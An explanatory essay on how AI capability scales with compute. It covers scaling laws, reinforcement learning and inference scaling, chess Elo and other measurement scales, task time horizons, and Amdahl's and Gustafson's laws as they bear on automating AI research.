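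The other comparison uses AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, it went from roughly the level of the 1,000th best human player to somewhat better than the best. Its total compute grew less than threefold in that time, which implies a gain of about four standard deviations for a tenfold increase. But progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and Greenblatt thinks the true figure for Go was lower.

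Some evidence therefore supports the figure for skill, though Greenblatt gives it "huge error bars". The figures for copies and speed are weaker, because he chose them as one plausible way to divide the gains and a developer could choose another.

Under the Redwood Research estimate, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of standard deviations of skill, so returns measured this way are logarithmic. The benefit of more compute therefore depends on how valuable each extra standard deviation is. Greenblatt thinks the best researcher at an AI company contributes much more than the median one, so that value could keep rising for a while. He also accepts that it might fall off soon after AI passes the best humans, where there is nobody to compare it with.

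### A company with slower researchers

Since nobody has yet run a laboratory with hundreds of thousands of expert AI researchers, Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 essay, approach the question from the other direction. They ask how badly a company would do if its researchers were fewer, slower and less talented than today's. Their three imaginary companies have the same total computing power for experiments:

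| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | none better than NormalCorp's median | typical of a leading AI company | all world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If slowing researchers down reduces progress that much, speeding them up should increase it about as much. He concludes that AutomatedCorp would improve its algorithms at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and more likely about 20 times as fast.

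The comparison assumes that nothing is special about the present speed and number of human researchers. To defend this, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. The aliens could worry that faster researchers would not help them much, because returns diminish just above their own level. Humans would know that this worry was mistaken, and have no particular reason to think it is more justified in their own case.

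The essay allows for some differences between the two steps. Adding people to a large team helps less than adding them to a small one, so SlowCorp's staff is only five times smaller than NormalCorp's, while AutomatedCorp's is 50 times larger. A week is also awkwardly short for starting and finishing any project.

A reader's comment on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raises a more serious problem. Today's companies have adapted to their current balance of researchers and chips. SlowCorp would suddenly have 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time to finish a normal training run. Part of its failure would come from this mismatch, and a company that had always worked under those conditions would do better. The gap between SlowCorp and NormalCorp may therefore overstate the gain from faster researchers.

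Another commenter argued that some ideas can only be tested on models close to the size of the largest ones. Extra researchers can't run more of those experiments without more chips. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size, though this would give up perhaps four years' worth of algorithmic progress.

Even Greenblatt's best guess, a 20-fold speed-up, implies steeply diminishing returns. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many researchers for 50 times as long, which amounts to 2,500 times as much labour, all of higher quality. That much labour would produce 50 times the output under square-root returns and about 12 times under logarithmic returns. Greenblatt's guess falls between the two, probably in part because AutomatedCorp has no more computing power for its experiments than NormalCorp.

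## How much does one model improve when it gets more compute?

Greenblatt's figure for skill is based mostly on a few exam results. Researchers have better data on the narrower question of how much a single model improves with more compute. A developer can use it in three main ways. *Pretraining* trains the model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. *Reinforcement learning* then has the model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *Inference compute* runs the finished model, and more of it lets the model write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers.

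### Scaling laws for training

Researchers score pretraining by the model's *loss*, a measure of prediction error. At each point in a text it hasn't seen, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model with a loss of 6 predicts about as well as someone guessing among 400 equally likely tokens, and a model with a loss of 3 predicts about as well as someone guessing among 20.

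In OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law when developers add compute, data or parameters, so multiplying the compute by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. Developers could therefore predict the loss of a much larger training run before paying for it. AI leaders such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei have credited this discovery with starting the race to build bigger models.

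Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they trained on. Increasing both in the same proportion works better, so 100 times the compute is best used to train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat a 280-billion-parameter model trained with about the same compute.

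### A million times the compute for half the error

The curve is smooth but very flat. Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, works out how flat in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). In the 2020 results, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply the compute by a factor F that satisfies

F^0.05 = 2, so F = 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000.

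In the original chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%. The loss falls somewhat faster with added data or parameters. By Ord's rounded exponents, halving it takes about 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the parameters, provided nothing else is in short supply.

Hoffmann's results change what the millionfold figure means. Their formula for loss includes a floor of about 1.69, which no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what a novelist will call the next character. If the developer divides the compute well between model size and data, the loss above the floor falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. By the same formula, the floor made up nearly nine-tenths of Chinchilla's loss.

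Ord considers the 2022 curve even worse than the 2020 one, because total loss falls more and more slowly as it nears the floor. But a model's abilities probably depend on the error above the floor, since the remaining error comes from noise that no reader could predict either. If so, the millionfold figure greatly exaggerates how much compute it takes to make a model noticeably better.

Experience with the GPT models supports this. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before it. Under the 2020 law, that increase would lower the loss by 19%, and each model was clearly better than its predecessor. Ord objects that in most fields people would expect much more than a clear improvement from 70 times the resources.

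### Thinking longer

OpenAI announced o1, its first *reasoning model*, in September 2024, having trained it with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute o1 used while answering. In both, the points lay close to a straight line.

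The horizontal axes were logarithmic, which means that the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. A straight line on such a chart has the formula

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same b points. If the first nine extra units of compute add 30 points, the next 30 points take 90 more units, and the 30 after that take 900. On an ordinary axis the line would climb steeply and then flatten.

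Ord reports in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that 100 times as much thinking raises o1's score from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. Ord finds nearly the same slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of the test and for several OpenAI models on a set of visual puzzles. Some other combinations of model and test level off earlier. No score can pass 100%, so the straight part of the trend is presumably the middle of an S-shaped curve.

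The line may also stop because a model can't make use of more reasoning than it produced in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, imagines a model whose training never let it write more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. Early reasoning models such as o1 seem to have gained nothing from thinking longer than they had in training, so one with this limit would have done no better with a million tokens than with 100,000. Some newer models keep improving well past the length they were trained on. Tillman calls this *compute extrapolation*, and thinks developers began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some subjects.

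### Reinforcement learning

The line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep as the line for inference. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised o1's score from roughly 33% to 66%. A developer therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases in reinforcement-learning compute for the same gain, so 100 times the reinforcement-learning compute matches 10 times the inference compute, and 10,000 times matches 100 times.

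Ord checked this rule against later models. From early o1 to o3, reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold and the score on a version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and, as the rule predicts, o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because developers had spent so little on it. Ord suggests that it might have added 1% to the cost of training o1 and 10% to the cost of training o3. By July 2025, Grok 4's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as its pretraining, according to a chart from xAI. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in that compute, which no developer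 could afford.

The rule rests on limited data. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that Ord was reading slopes from a few points. The percentages Ord quotes imply that reinforcement learning needs a 4,000- to 7,000-fold increase to match 100 times the inference, which he rounds up to 10,000.

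Better methods can also increase the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. In an experiment cited by Epoch AI, a newer form of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase as an older one. Doubling the gain would close the gap with inference, though the experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3. Each tenfold increase would still add a fixed number of points, so the returns would remain logarithmic.

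Results from 2025 fit the view that scale alone produced only moderate gains. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes having thought that much more reinforcement learning might suddenly make AI much better at programming. Developers did scale it up, and several also trained models much bigger than GPT-4, but no very large jump followed. However, the length of software tasks that AI could complete doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than the historical average of about 210 days.

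### Did the slopes change in 2026?

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord argued that the growth of pretraining compute had stalled, leaving developers with the more expensive methods. Figures OpenAI released in November 2026 suggest that the stall was temporary. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) reported the loss of the company's models on a fixed dataset. Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted 13 of these models by release date in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

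That chart has dates along the bottom, so it can't show whether each unit of compute now produces more improvement. gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large amount of unused computing power at about the same time. If so, the company was catching up, and the returns to compute may be the same as before.

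Pretraining loss also doesn't measure a large part of what makes current models good. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, uses loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

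In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among downloadable reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result may not hold for the leading companies' private models. If it does, a scaling law for pretraining describes only about half of recent progress.

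### Why poor returns went with fast progress

If a model's score rises with the logarithm of compute, exponential growth in compute makes the score rise linearly over time. For example, if a score rises by 30 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows tenfold a year, the score rises by 30 points a year. *The Scaling Paradox* uses estimates close to this tenfold growth. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, so effective compute grew about 12-fold a year.

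Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index, and the best models' scores on it have risen in a nearly straight line over time. Scores rose 6 points a year for models without long reasoning, and they have risen 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Long reasoning therefore more than doubled the speed of progress, which adding compute to the old method had not done.

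The same arithmetic means that progress will slow if compute stops growing exponentially and nothing replaces that growth. Ord made this point in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026. He expected a noticeable slowdown to start in 2027, so rapid progress during 2026 is not evidence against his prediction.

Better algorithms usually reduce the compute needed for every step of improvement by the same factor, so the ratio between one step and the next stays the same. If a certain improvement takes 70 times as much compute this year, it will probably still take 70 times as much next year, but from a lower starting amount. Much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's published methods and each year's public text. Between 2019 and 2025, better text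 made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

Together those gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year, well short of the threefold estimate. But the largest models in the experiment used about a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's training compute, and some improvements may help more in full-size models.

Small reductions in error have also made new tasks possible. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's data and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The loss fell by less than a quarter from GPT-3.5, which often failed at school mathematics, to this model, which does original research, although reinforcement learning and longer thinking also contributed to the improvement.

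Long tasks are one reason for this. Suppose a proof or a program has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets 98% of steps right finishes 13% of such tasks. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore determine whether the model is useful.

Forecasters who expected slow progress have mostly been wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the forecasting panel, predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

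Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

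Todd gives two main reasons for his mistakes. He had expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to fall partway back to the older trend. He also hadn't appreciated that, on a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores can turn into high ones quickly.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters were nearly right about FrontierMath, with a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 and a result of 40.7%. In 2026, though, even a forecast for less than a year ahead soon looked too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January prediction that, by the end of the year, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, though the estimate was very uncertain.

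These records show that anyone who inferred slow progress from the flat scaling curves would have been badly wrong. But because they track progress over time, they don't show that returns to compute are high.

### A thousand times the compute

The measured slopes suggest roughly how much a human-level system would improve if it suddenly had 1,000 times the compute. The last column of the table converts each gain into steps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, using Ord's estimate that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth about as much as 100 times the pretraining compute.

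| Use of the extra compute | 10 times as much | 1,000 times as much | GPT-sized steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | loss falls 11% | loss falls 29% | about 1.6 |
| Thinking longer | 30 more points on a mathematics test | up to 90 more points, if the test has room | about 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15 more points | 45 more points | about 0.5 |

Nobody has measured these slopes for a system at human level on every task, and a better training method could make them steeper. At the current slopes, a thousandfold increase in compute improves one model by roughly one or two generations. That could take a human-level system well past the best people in many fields, but it is far less than a thousandfold gain on any of these measures.

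A thousand nodes, each enough to run one copy, are far too few to train a better model. In the earlier example, the training cluster could run 58,000 copies, so 1,000 nodes would need about 16 years just to repeat the original training run. The owner could use the nodes to let one copy think for longer, but that would help only if the system can use more thinking than it did in training. Otherwise, it would be better to run 1,000 copies.

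If the developer's whole training cluster grew a thousandfold, it could train a much better model in the usual few months. By Hoffmann's rule, the new model would have about 32 times as many parameters and need about 32 times as much text, which the developer would have to find or generate. Each copy would also use about 32 times as much compute, so the enlarged cluster could run only about 32 times as many copies as before.

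At 12-fold a year, effective compute grows a thousandfold in about 2.8 years, so a sudden thousandfold increase would fit nearly three years of ordinary growth into a single training run. The improvement would probably be smaller than what the field achieved in its last three years, because so much of that progress came from new methods such as reasoning.

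## Is the logarithm a fact about AI or about how it is measured?

Ten identical loudspeakers put out ten times as many watts of sound as one, and a hundred put out a hundred times as many. Ten loudspeakers are 10 decibels louder than one, and a hundred are 20 decibels louder. Adding loudspeakers therefore gives linear returns when the sound is measured in watts and logarithmic returns when the same sound is measured in decibels.

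Scores for AI have the same problem. Anyone who claims that intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute has to choose a scale for intelligence, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Ord points out that even if researchers could rank every AI system by intelligence, they would still have to decide how far apart to place the systems on the scale.

### Chess on three scales

Chess players have *Elo ratings*, and the gap between two ratings predicts how a match will go. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, a player who is D rating points ahead can expect this share of the points:

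share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

An Elo lead of 400 gives an expected score of 10/11, or odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 800 gives odds of 100 to 1.

The formula comes from the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each player a numerical strength. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare the model to a lottery in which each player holds as many tickets as their strength and one draw picks the winner. A player with ten times as many tickets as the opponent has 10 to 1 odds of winning.

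Neumann and Gros (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that the Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of rating points, it also multiplies strength by the same factor. Strength therefore grows as a power law in compute when the rating grows logarithmically.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points. They concluded that linear improvement takes exponentially more computing power, and contrasted this with the power laws that economists usually assume. But a 242-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by 10^(242/400), or about four. Measured by those odds, strength grows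 as compute to the power 0.6, slightly better than square-root returns. Thompson later co-wrote *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which treats the chess result as a power law.

The table applies the 242-point figure to a program that plays against its original version.

| Compute | Rating gain | Odds against the original | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 times | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
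| 100 times | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 times | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,452 | about 4,300 to 1 | 99.98% |

The returns are logarithmic in the second column, follow a power law in the third, and almost stop after the first few rows in the last. Fogelson and colleagues note that beating the world champion takes no more compute than a cheap smartphone has.

Progress over time also looks different on each scale. Ord objects to papers that call improvement in computer chess linear, because the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Each year, the programs in Thompson's data gained about 38 rating points, which raised those odds by about 24%.

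Returns to compute differ between games whichever scale people choose. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs to play the board game Hex and found a gain of 500 rating points for every tenfold increase in training compute. That multiplies the odds of winning by 18, so returns in Hex were superlinear on the strength scale. Neumann and Gros found an exponent of only 0.55 for Connect Four and Pentago, so compute helped more in Hex, at least with the programs tested. In all three games the trend ended when the programs reached nearly perfect play.

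Jones describes a simple model that behaves much like Hex. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and whoever draws the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins two-thirds of the time, so the odds of winning rise linearly with compute. Jones suggests that the numbers might correspond to strategies, but accepts that the match with Hex could be a coincidence.

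Two distributions can give the same odds of winning but make the winning number grow differently with extra draws. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten averages 0.91 and the best of 1,000 averages 0.999, so extra draws soon add almost nothing. If there is no upper limit but large numbers are exponentially rarer, each doubling of the draws raises the best number by about the same amount, so the best number grows logarithmically.

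### When most games are draws

The rating scale can also make returns appear to shrink. In *time odds matches*, a set of tests from October 2021, chess programs played copies of themselves that had twice as long to think. Going from one second a move to two gained Fruit 2.1, a relatively weak program, 121 rating points, but gained the much stronger Stockfish 14 only 38. Going from eight seconds to sixteen gained Stockfish 24 points.

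But Stockfish drew 84% of its games in the one-second match, and Fruit drew 39%. The published scores and draw rates imply that the Stockfish with more time won about five games for each one it lost, while the Fruit with more time won between three and four. If only decisive games count, the extra second helped the stronger program more, though Stockfish's ratio is rough because it lost so few games.

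Adam Hair, in the forum discussion *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, calls the shrinking gains an artefact and says they shrink much less when draws are left out. A contributor to *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* (2021) thinks the gains may even grow if draws are ignored. By the project's own figures, Stockfish 17.1 gained up to 20 rating points, enough for only 53% of the points in a match, yet it won nearly twice as many pairs of games as it lost.

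### Small errors and long tasks

A similar choice of scale arises with the percentage of answers a model gets right. As in the earlier example of a 100-step proof, suppose that any mistake ruins a task. If each of its n steps succeeds with probability p, regardless of the others, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. The length of task that the model finishes half the time is the n for which pⁿ = 0.5, so

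n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

At 99% accuracy per step, the task length with a 50% chance of success is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is about 693 steps. Improving per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore makes this length ten times as great.

| Success per step | Errors in 10,000 steps | Length finished half the time | Length finished 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
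| 90% | 1,000 | 7 steps | less than 1 step |
| 99% | 100 | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. People are often paid for their time, so the length of task an AI can finish may be a better guide to its economic value.

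A power law can still give poor returns. According to Fogelson and colleagues, a small error rate is roughly proportional to the part of the loss above Hoffmann's floor. Halving that part takes about 90 times the compute, so task length would double with every 90-fold increase. This is a power law with an exponent of only about 0.15, and a thousandfold increase in compute would make tasks about three times as long. A logarithmic curve that starts at 1 and adds 1 with each doubling of compute would stay ahead of this power law until compute had grown about ten-billionfold.

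Task lengths have grown much faster than that. Historically, they have doubled every seven months on average while effective compute grew 12-fold a year, so each doubling took about four times as much compute, which is close to square-root returns. But calculating returns this way means attributing to compute the effects of everything that changed over the period, including the arrival of reasoning models.

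The formula also assumes that a model is equally reliable at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance of having made no mistakes would have fallen to half only after about 69 turns.

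The trouble arose partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models became less accurate at turn 100. Making the models larger didn't fix this problem, but it didn't affect the Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes a model never corrects its mistakes. A model that corrected nine out of ten mistakes could complete tasks about ten times as long.

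### What a time horizon measures

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures AI progress mainly by the length of tasks models can complete. Length here means how long a task takes a skilled person, and the AI may take much more or less time. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR estimates it by fitting a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time for each task, and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

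A model with a two-hour horizon still fails half of all two-hour tasks. If the constant-error formula held, the tasks it completed 99% of the time would be 69 times shorter, or less than two minutes long. A long horizon is therefore most useful when someone can easily check the result and try again.

If an hour of human work always contains about the same number of steps, the time horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, even when the percentage of correct steps barely changes. Time horizons can therefore grow exponentially while the accuracy curve looks almost flat.

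Ord considers what an infinite time horizon would mean. A time horizon is somewhat like *mean time between failures*, which engineers often use to measure a machine's reliability and which becomes infinite if the machine never fails. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, which are mostly routine professional work on a computer. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less compute.

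Physicists make a related distinction about black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description had an infinity at the edge of the black hole, which later physicists showed was only an effect of his coordinates. The infinity at the centre remained in every coordinate system. An infinite time horizon would be like the infinity at the edge, because the same system would have reached 100% on a percentage scale.

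### Is the logarithm of compute the natural scale?

An essay posted on LessWrong in 2026 argued that the most natural scale for intelligence is the logarithm of effective compute. As AI improves, its score on a test usually follows an S-shaped *logistic curve*. On a logarithmic axis, these curves are symmetrical and have similar widths. Scores on most tests rise from 10% to 90% when effective compute increases by a factor of between 3 and 100. On an ordinary axis, the curves would be lopsided, and those for harder tests would be far wider. The author prefers the logarithmic scale because it gives the simplest description.

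The author then compares AI tests with IQ tests. Some IQ tests use *item response theory*, which puts people and questions on a common scale so that a person's chance of answering each question correctly follows a logistic curve. That chance typically rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. AI typically goes through the same range on a test with about ten times the effective compute, so the author equates a tenfold increase with roughly 50 IQ points, with a range of 25 to 100. At 50 points per tenfold increase, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 10¹⁸ times the effective compute.

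These numbers are very uncertain. The essay converts the time that tests last, about a year, to compute by assuming that effective compute grows tenfold a year. It also cites a project that gave AI models IQ tests and found gains of only 15 to 20 points a year. The author considers this an underestimate because AI abilities are so uneven.

One commenter objected that these curves result from how the tests are designed. Designers don't publish tests that current models have already mastered, and they set the difficulty so that a new test will stay useful for a while. Scores on any fixed test must also level off as they approach 100%. The curves would therefore look much the same however quickly AI was improving. The author replied that the curves are still simpler on a logarithmic axis, but the designers' choices could explain that too.

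Fogelson and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the designers. If an answer needs T tokens and the model's loss per token is L above the floor, the chance of getting every token right is roughly e^(−LT). Since L falls as a power of compute, this chance follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute. If halving L takes 90 times the compute, raising the chance from 10% to 90% would take about 500 million times the compute. Real scores follow roughly the same shape but have risen much faster, so reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and other improvements must matter a great deal.

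Even perfectly logistic curves would not show that returns are logarithmic. If a score follows a logistic curve against the logarithm of compute, the odds of success follow a power law in compute, as in chess. When a score goes from 10% to 90%, the odds go from 1 in 9 to 9 to 1, an 81-fold increase. If that takes ten times the compute, the odds grow superlinearly, almost with the square of compute. The essay's figures therefore support "50 more IQ points" and "81 times the odds" equally well, and choosing between them requires a reason other than the curve's shape.

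### Which scale matters for takeoff?

One such reason is what people gain from the improvement. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power made three-day weather forecasts about a third of a degree more accurate. They cite an estimate that forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy, so even small improvements could be valuable.

Tenfold more computing power was associated with a 43-percentage-point rise in BP's success rate in exploratory oil drilling. If the rate started at 40%, it would reach 83%, and BP would need about 1.2 wells for each success instead of 2.5. A well on land costs roughly $5 million to $8 million. The rate couldn't rise another 43 points, because it can't exceed 100%.

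Fogelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so a better model helps little once almost every piece is correct. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, and keeps benefiting as the error rate falls.

How much an AI laboratory gains from higher reliability depends on whether it has more projects to run. Suppose a research project has 10,000 steps, and a person needs an hour to find and fix each mistake. At 99% reliability per step, the project needs 100 hours of human help. At 99.9% it needs ten hours, and at 99.99% it needs one. If the laboratory has only one project, the first improvement saves 90 hours and the second saves nine. If it has plenty of projects and chips but few people, each improvement lets the same staff run ten times as many projects,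 until something other than human help runs short.

For takeoff, the most relevant measure is how quickly AI research produces the next improvement. IQ gains can't be used to estimate this without some way to convert them into research speed. If every 50 points doubled the speed of research, and each tenfold increase in compute added 50 points, a thousandfold increase in compute would make research eight times as fast. If every 50 points instead added a fixed amount of speed, research speed would grow logarithmically with compute.

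The large gap that Greenblatt sees between the best and the median researcher supports the first possibility, at least within the human range. There is hardly any evidence beyond that range. Even the essay's author accepts that nobody knows how many valuable problems become solvable at each new level of intelligence.

The total value of AI's work is a less direct guide to how fast AI will improve. A model that handles customer service cheaply could earn enormous revenue without speeding up AI research, except by paying for more chips. A small improvement in choosing experiments might earn nothing at first but still lead to the next model months sooner.

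Some conclusions about runaway growth hold on many scales, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But to estimate how fast research would go, economists need a scale with definite units. Recent models of the feedback loop therefore often measure efficiency instead of intelligence. Efficiency determines how many copies of the AI the hardware can hold.

Efficiency also has limits as a measure. Ord notes that even unlimited effective compute might do little for AI in subjects where nobody has a clear way to judge the quality of its answers. The number of copies is a definite quantity, but how much they speed up research depends on how well they can divide the work.

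## When do a thousand copies do a thousand times the work?

On independent tasks, such as translating unrelated letters, a thousand copies do a thousand times the work of one. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008) lists text search and read-only database queries as computing tasks of this kind, because no processor has to wait for another. AI research includes plenty of work like this, such as checking log files for a known fault.

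The returns stay linear only while there are enough tasks for every copy. Hamann and Reina (2020) point out in *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* that a system can run short of tasks as well as workers. If each letter needs one translator, a million copies finish a thousand letters no sooner than a thousand copies do.

Most projects don't split so neatly, and the returns then depend on what prevents them from splitting.

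### Steps that have to wait

Suppose a project takes one node 100 days, and five of those days are spent on steps that must happen one after another. A thousand nodes can share the other 95 days of work and finish it in a little over two hours, but the sequential steps still take five days. The project now takes about 5.1 days, which is 19.6 times as fast. Even an unlimited number of nodes couldn't make it more than 20 times as fast.

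This is *Amdahl's law*. If σ is the share of the work that has to happen in order, then

speedup = N / (1 + σ(N − 1)),

and the speedup can never exceed 1/σ. With σ = 0.05, 19 nodes already make the project ten times as fast, and the next 981 nodes don't quite double that.

The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer then at IBM, although his paper contained no equations. Amdahl (1967) argued against the idea that the future lay in connecting many processors. About 40% of the instructions computers carried out were "housekeeping", which organised data and seemed impossible to divide between processors. He thought designers might halve that share but probably not cut it to a third, so extra processors could make a computer at most five to seven times as fast. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

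Running a copy on faster hardware shortens the sequential steps, which adding more copies cannot do. In the 100-day project, a node ten times as fast would finish the five days of sequential steps in half a day.

### Bigger problems instead of faster answers

Twenty-one years later, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups that seemed impossible under Amdahl's law. At Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, his team ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Sequential work made up 0.4% to 0.8% of the programs, so Amdahl's formula predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but the team achieved 1,016 to 1,021.

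This happened because the team had made the problems bigger to suit the machine. Engineers usually use a more powerful computer to run a more detailed simulation rather than to run the same one faster. The extra detail adds work that the processors can share, while sequential steps such as loading the program take about as long as before.

Suppose a job runs for an hour on 1,000 nodes and spends 5% of that time, or three minutes, on sequential steps. One node would need the same three minutes plus 57,000 minutes for everything else, so the 1,000 nodes are 950 times as fast. In general, if s is the sequential share of the running time on the large machine,

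speedup = s + (1 − s)N.

Both formulas give a speedup of 950 for this job. Amdahl's uses the sequential share on a single node, where the three sequential minutes would be only 0.005% of the total. Amdahl and Gustafson disagreed about whether the sequential share stays the same when people get more processors, and Gustafson was right that it shrinks for many scientific programs.

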